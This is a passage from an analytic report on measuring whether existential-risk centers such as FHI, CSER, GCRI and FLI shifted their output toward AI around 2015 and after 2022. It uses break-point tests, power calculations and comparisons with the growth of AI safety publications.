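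No comparable coded sample exists for 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the AI share of CSER's communications has risen or fallen. The best recent evidence is the master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience that CSER began in October 2025. A degree commits staff for years, and a center that had decided to work only on AI would be unlikely to choose that title. The title doesn't give an AI share, but a coder could calculate one by classifying the modules and weighting them by teaching hours, and could repeat this each year as the syllabus changes.

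GCRI publishes newsletters and annual reports, but nobody appears to have coded them by subject. Its newsletters often introduce papers, such as one on lessons for AI from other global risks. Counting both a paper and its announcement would automatically make the communications share agree with the publication share. For an organization with one employee, a useful communications series would include only talks, interviews and articles that don't announce a paper.

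### Mission statements as a measure

Mission statements can be a poor measure of a center's attention to AI, though they are attractive to code because they are short, official and easy to find in web archives. FHI's goals, for example, never named AI. In the 2005 and 2007 versions that Sandberg reproduces, FHI promised to study "anticipated technological developments", but from 2008 onwards the goals didn't mention technology at all. In 2017 FHI shortened its mission to exploring what people can do now to ensure "a long flourishing future".

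Over the same years, AI safety and governance became what Sandberg calls one of FHI's "signature topics", but the AI share of the mission statements stayed at 0%. The statements also became less technological, although the research became more so.

FHI's other public work would have been a better guide. Sandberg names eight staff whom the UK Parliament invited to give evidence. Their research fields suggest that three or four worked on AI, two on biosecurity and the rest on risk in general. Weighting this work by audience size would again let one item swamp the rest, this time in favor of pandemics. A pandemic forecasting site that FHI researchers set up in 2020 had 10,000 users a day, so a few months of it would outweigh years of seminars and reports on AI.

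FLI's formal mission has also hardly changed. Its 2023 and 2024 annual reports have almost identical mission sections on "transformative technology", neither of which mentions AI. Yet the opening letter of the 2024 report is almost entirely about AI. A coder who read only the mission would class FLI as a generalist organization.

FLI's less formal descriptions of itself have changed more. A profile attached to its podcast in 2021 lists AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as its focus areas, which gives AI a quarter under equal split. In late 2026, the menu on its home page has three focus areas, without climate change, and the headline below it is "Fighting for a human future", followed by a sentence about AI remaking the world. The standard description FLI now attaches to its posts calls it "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", which is the clearest sign in any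 channel that FLI now regards itself as an AI organization.

That description also appears beneath Galef's post from January 2015, when FLI was a new institute run by volunteers. Collecting the post automatically and using its date would make it look as if FLI had called itself an AI think tank from the start. Using archived copies avoids this error, as it does for staff pages.

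## Testing for turning points around 2015 and after 2022

A rise in the AI share after 2015 or 2022 counts as a turning point only if it exceeds ordinary year-to-year variation and fits that date better than other dates. Most of the centers' records are too short or have too many gaps for this test. GCRI's list of dated papers is the longest, so this section uses it as the example.

### Fixing the dates and the model

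Before looking at the series, the measurer should write down the candidate dates, the scope, the counting rule and any allowance for delay. The "after" period begins in 2015 for the first date and in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, for the second. Three scopes, four counting rules and two delays make 24 versions of the test, and about one of them would find a significant change at the usual 5% level even if nothing had changed.

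The next step is to separate a jump in level from a change in slope. A standard model does this with

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *p* is the AI share in year *t*, *T* is the candidate date, and *D* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The coefficient *b* is the trend before *T*, *c* is the jump at *T*, and *d* is the change in slope. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the fitted share between 0% and 100%.

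A before-and-after comparison that ignores the existing trend can show a false jump. If a center's AI share rises by four points every year, from 10% in 2012 to 50% in 2022, it averages 14% for 2012 to 2014 and 36% for 2015 to 2022. The comparison shows a rise of 22 points at 2015, although the share rose by only four points that year, as it did every other year.

The measurer then fits the series with and without the break, and scores each fit by its log-likelihood:

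*L* = Σ [*k* × ln *p* + (*n* − *k*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *n* is the number of papers the center published in a given year, *k* is the number of those on AI, and *p* is the AI share that the fit assigns to that year. A higher *L* means that the fit makes the actual counts more probable. Adding a break can never lower *L*, because it gives the fit at least one more number to adjust. A break therefore counts as a turning point only if twice the gain in *L* exceeds about 3.84 for one extra number, or 5.99 for two, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

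### GCRI's papers as a worked example

GCRI's *Publications* lists the institute's academic articles from 2013 to 2024. Going by their titles, 19 of the 52 articles from 2013 to 2022 are about AI under the medium scope. The last column below shows, for each year, the test statistic (twice the gain in *L*) for a single jump at the start of that year, in a model without a trend.

| Year | AI articles | All articles | Statistic for a jump at the start of the year |
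| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 0 | 7 | |
| 2014 | 0 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 6 | 10.4 |
| 2016 | 0 | 3 | 18.5 |
| 2017 | 5 | 8 | 23.3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 2019 | 0 | 2 | 12.2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 17.5 |
| 2021 | 7 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

GCRI published no AI articles in 2015 or 2016, so 2015 can't be the year its papers changed. A jump in 2015 still passes the test, with a statistic of 10.4 against a threshold of 3.84, but only because 2015 is close to 2017, which fits far better. Eight of the nine possible dates pass, so each has to be compared with the others. Testing 2015 alone would have put the turning point in the wrong year.

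### Why a searched date needs a stricter standard

The 2017 date came from testing nine dates and keeping the one with the strongest result, which makes a false positive more likely than testing a single date chosen in advance. If the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. They overlap, so the real chance is lower but still well above 5%. A simple correction divides the 5% risk by nine, which raises the significance threshold from 3.84 to about 7.7.

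The statistic for a 2017 jump is 23.3, which also meets that standard, but two further checks weaken the evidence for it. The first allows for a trend. A smooth rise with no jump fits GCRI's record almost as well as a 2017 jump does, with the same number of parameters. Once the model includes the trend, a jump in 2015 adds only 0.8 to the statistic. A jump in 2017 adds 4.6, which would be enough for a date fixed in advance but not for one found by searching.

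The second check is for clustering, because the test treats each paper as a separate draw, but one grant or co-author can produce several papers on the same subject. If papers were independent, the chance that all 19 AI articles would fall in the last six of the ten years is about 1 in 90,000. A cruder calculation treats each year as a single unit. GCRI published no AI articles in five of the ten years. If the order of the years were random, the chance that the first four would all be among those five is about 1 in 42, which is still suggestive but much weaker evidence.

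GCRI's AI share almost certainly rose in the later 2010s, since it went from 0 of 19 papers to 19 of 33. It is much less clear whether the share jumped in 2017 or climbed over several years. The timing also depends on which version of each paper is counted. GCRI first issued one of the five AI articles of 2017 as a working paper in 2016, and the digital identifier of another contains the year 2016.

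The subject matter changed as well. Four of the five AI titles from 2017 mention artificial superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, but none of the seven from 2021 does. The 2021 titles cover topics such as certification, corporate governance and sustainability, so a series under the narrow scope would probably peak and decline earlier.

### How small the numbers are

FHI published too few technical reports to show whether AI's share of them changed around 2015. Judging by title, one of the four reports from 2012 to 2014 concerns AI (25%), as do five of the 16 from 2015 to 2022 (31%). The 95% intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, which behaves reasonably well with small counts, are about 5% to 70% for the first period and 14% to 56% for the second. The interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 42 points to a rise of about 38.

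The list of reports is complete, so the statement that five of 16 were about AI has no sampling error. But a turning point is a change in FHI's tendency to work on AI, and the same tendency could easily have produced four such reports or seven. The interval describes that uncertainty, but not the additional uncertainty about how to classify each report.

The number of items needed for a reliable test follows from a standard formula. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it if it is real), each period needs about

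*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

items. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% false-alarm risk with the 80% power. For a rise from 30% to 50%, this gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90.

| Rise to be detected | Items needed in each period |
| --- | --- |
| 30% to 40% | 353 |
| 30% to 50% | 90 |
| 30% to 60% | 39 |
| 30% to 70% | 21 |

Even the last row asks for more reports than FHI issued in either period. Clustered papers need larger numbers still.

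A change after 2022 would be easier to detect at CSER. Its two coded lists, of 12 items each, cover six months and four months, so at that pace it would produce 90 items in two and a half to four years. Nearly four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared, and coding all of CSER's publications since 2019 would probably reveal a rise of 20 percentage points in AI's share. A rise of ten points would be too small to detect.

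### Delays

Funding, hiring and publications change at different times after the same event, as the dated entries in *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* roughly show for FHI. FLI announced its AI grants on 1 July 2015, including $1.5 million for a new center at FHI on AI strategy. FHI then made three AI hires in 2016. In February 2017 it held a workshop with the Cambridge centers on malicious uses of AI, and the report on that subject appeared in February 2018, more than two and a half years after the grants were announced.

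GCRI had a similar delay. In a notice reproduced in its *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, GCRI announced that it too had won an FLI grant, for a project on artificial superintelligence. Its run of articles on that subject begins in 2016 or 2017, depending on which version is counted. The grant is a plausible cause, so the turning point may have come in 2015 for GCRI's funding but later for its papers.

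Publication delays also make a sudden jump look gradual. Suppose the AI share of a center's new projects jumps from 30% to 60% in January 2015, and a third of each year's projects are published after one year, a third after two and a third after three. The published share is then 30% in 2015, 40% in 2016, 50% in 2017 and 60% in 2018. A test for a jump in 2015 would find none, and a test for a change in slope would work better.

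The remedy for publication delay is to allow, say, two years for journal papers and none for communications. These allowances should be fixed before seeing the data, because choosing the delay that gives the clearest result is another way of searching for a turning-point date. Books don't fit any fixed allowance. *Superintelligence*, for example, took about five years from first plan to publication.

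### The 2020 dip and the missing years

The 2020 dip in papers on catastrophic risk can distort either test. Jehn and colleagues did not find the same dip in scientific publishing as a whole. A simple fix is to give 2020 its own term in the model, so that it cannot shift the trend, and to report the result with and without that year. This matters most at CSER, where any "before" period for a test at 2023 would include the pandemic.

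FHI's technical reports include none from 2014 or 2023, so the AI share for those years is missing, not zero, and interpolating from neighboring years would invent data. FLI's podcast has a longer gap, between a coded sample from 2020 and 2021 and another from spring 2026. If the AI share differs between the two samples, the change could have come in any of the years between.

Incomplete collection can also create a false turning point. In *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), the number of preprints on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at first seemed to collapse after 2019. The team had built on an older collection that ended in 2020, and suspected that it had missed recent work. When they trained a classifier to find the missing papers and added them, the count rose steeply instead. A series taken from FHI's frozen website could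 show a similar false decline.

### FHI turned in 2011

Sandberg dates the start of FHI's pivot to the Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011, the first FHI conference devoted explicitly to AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk, and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the participants.

That book began as a chapter in a more general book on existential risk, which Bostrom started in 2009. The chapter on AI became so long that he made it a separate project. An FHI study group discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers. FHI was also ending its work on cognitive enhancement, because it expected enhancement to matter less than catastrophic risk or AI. So at first, AI work replaced work on enhancement at least as much as it replaced work on other risks.

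FHI's events provide a check. The timeline is meant to include every conference and workshop that FHI organized or hosted. Adding two conferences that only Sandberg mentions gives these totals:

| Period | Events | Mainly about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 to 2010 | 10 | 0 (0%) |
| 2011 to 2014 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 2015 to 2017 | 7 | 4 (57%) |

A difference as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. The evidence is slightly circular because the count includes the conference Sandberg chose to mark the turn, but leaving it out hardly changes the result. Under the medium scope used here, the 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation does not count as AI.

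There is no sign of a rise between the second and third rows. For FHI, 2015 stands out mainly for funding, because the FLI money and a €2 million European grant arrived that year. Of the four research fellows the timeline lists as joining in 2015, only Owain Evans worked on AI. The others came to work on philosophy, insurance risk and population ethics. A series that begins in 2012 starts after FHI's turn toward AI, so it will probably show a continuation in 2015.

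### What 2017 and 2018 add

The Governance of AI Program launched in late 2017, so 2017 is a better candidate than 2015 for a second increase in AI's share of FHI's output. The technical reports can't be used to confirm this, because Dafoe's team published elsewhere. Three of the nine reports from 2012 to 2016 concern AI, as do three of the 11 from 2017 to 2022.

The £13.3 million grant of 2018 is less likely to mark a rise in AI's share. FHI was expanding in several directions around then, with doctoral scholarships in subjects from law to zoology, so its other work may have grown as fast as its AI work.

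A combined series for the four centers would probably show a change in 2017 anyway, because GCRI's AI articles begin in earnest that year and CSER's first papers start to appear. Part of that change would be a composition effect. The 2015 grants may have contributed to the rise at both FHI and GCRI, so the two rises aren't independent evidence of a change across the field.

### The record after 2022

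FHI's output provides almost no evidence about the period after 2022. Apart from its closing report, its last three technical reports date from 2022, and none is about AI. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), FHI's former governance team, now GovAI, calls 2025 its most productive research year yet, but that output no longer belongs to FHI. The test therefore relies on the other three centers.

**FLI** mostly shows continuity. It opened in 2014, so it has no baseline for testing a change around 2015. After 2022, the AI share of its open letters hardly changed under the medium scope. The share rose under the narrow scope, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12 whether or not the two doubtful letters on regulation are counted, so the shift towards advanced AI is likely but not established.

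A rise as large as the one in its podcast's AI share would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. That would be statistically significant if the podcast were the only channel tested, but it is one of several, and the two samples are five years apart. FLI's highlighted grants look most like a break because their AI share rose steeply in 2023, but that rise was a return to the pattern of FLI's first grant round.

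The data on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (**CSER**) can't be used to test for either turning point, because its staff research starts too late to show a change around 2015 and its coded publication lists end too early to show one after 2022. A page on CSER's website also lists 29 reports. Judging by their titles, six (21%) are about AI, the same share as in the coded lists. The reports are undated but seem to run from newest to oldest, and three of the top four are about AI, compared with three of the other 25.

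The evidence for this apparent recent turn disappears after correcting for how the cut was chosen. Chance would produce a split this uneven at any one preselected cut only about 2% of the time, but the cut after the fourth report was chosen by looking at the list, which can be cut in 28 places. Cutting at *Future Proof*, the 2021 report, gives 3 AI reports among the 13 above it (23%) and 3 among the 16 from *Future Proof* down (19%).

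**GCRI** is the only center with a dated series of papers from both before and after 2022. AI's share of its articles fell from 58% (19 of 33) in 2017 to 2022 to 20% (two of ten) in 2023 and 2024. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the short commentaries and book reviews that GCRI lists separately are included, the fall is much smaller, from 51% (20 of 39) to 33% (four of 12).

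The most likely reason for the fall is staffing. Six of the seven AI articles from 2021 had co-authors, and as the team at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute shrank after 2022, the list depended more on what Baum and a few collaborators chose to write. The list shows no sign of a turn towards AI after ChatGPT, but ten articles are too few to rule one out, and the list ends in 2024.

### Growth in AI safety research everywhere

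AI research of every kind was growing quickly around both 2015 and 2022. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading conferences and finds that growth sped up after 2015 in every subfield. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that growth sped up again from 2022 and argues that topics within AI tend to rise in abrupt phases. The number of AI safety papers should therefore have risen after both dates, even without a special turn towards safety.

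Counts of safety research rise, but not all from the same year. Juric and colleagues date the increase from 2015. They tuned their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, but they did not read all the papers or test for a break. Most of the growth came from interpretability (explaining how AI systems reach their outputs), much of it with near-term uses in fields such as medicine and transport. Research on AI policy was negligible until 2018, so FHI's governance program started slightly before the wider literature began to grow.

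*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) puts the start of the growth in 2016. Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 alignment articles in 2017 and more than 400 by 2022. Part of the increase comes from the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and supplied many of the articles.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives the best evidence for a turning point after 2022 because it measures AI safety's share of all papers. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. That share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The 95% intervals are about 1.3% to 1.7% for 2023 and 3.7% to 4.3% for 2024, so this sample is large enough to show a sharp rise clearly.

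The classification of papers is less certain than the arithmetic. A second model agreed closely with the first on which papers to consider (a kappa of 0.89) but only moderately on whether safety was a real aim of the paper (0.46). A human reviewer sided with the first model in 29 of 34 cases where the two disagreed on that question. This disagreement could shift the level of the series, but it could explain the jump in 2024 only if it changed suddenly that year.

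### Did the centers move more than their surroundings?

Whether a center's AI share changed more than its field's depends on which field is used for comparison. In the literature on catastrophic risk, AI's share has stayed at about a quarter since 2010. GCRI's share clearly changed more, rising from well below that level to well above it and then returning to about a quarter. CSER's share, at 21%, is close to the field's. FLI's share was far above the field's from its first year, so FLI differs from the field but did not move away from it. FHI turned toward AI in 2011, before any of the dates that these studies give for the growth of AI safety research.

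AI research is the more demanding comparison, at least after 2022. Safety's share of AI conference papers rose from 1.5% to 6.4% between 2023 and 2025, which multiplied the odds that a paper was about safety by about 4.5. A center with an AI share of 25% would have to reach about 60% to match that. The comparison is loose, since a biologist at CSER who takes up AI makes a bigger change than a computer scientist who takes up safety. But AI's share of GCRI's papers fell, its share of FLI's letters had little room to rise, and nobody has yet counted CSER's papers from those years.

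Interpretability, attacks on models and training models to behave make up 72% of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 of the papers deal with controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of the growth was in technical work that the existential-risk centers seldom did, so a center could have kept its AI share steady while the field around it changed substantially.

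For the earlier period, the centers' output is hard to separate from the wider field's. The most prolific author in Kirchner and colleagues' collection is FHI's Stuart Armstrong, with at least 239 of about 3,200 articles. If those posts counted as FHI's output, they would outnumber its technical reports by about nine to one, and some of FHI's growth would be counted twice, once as its own and once as the field's. A fair comparison has to exclude work by the centers' staff from the wider count.
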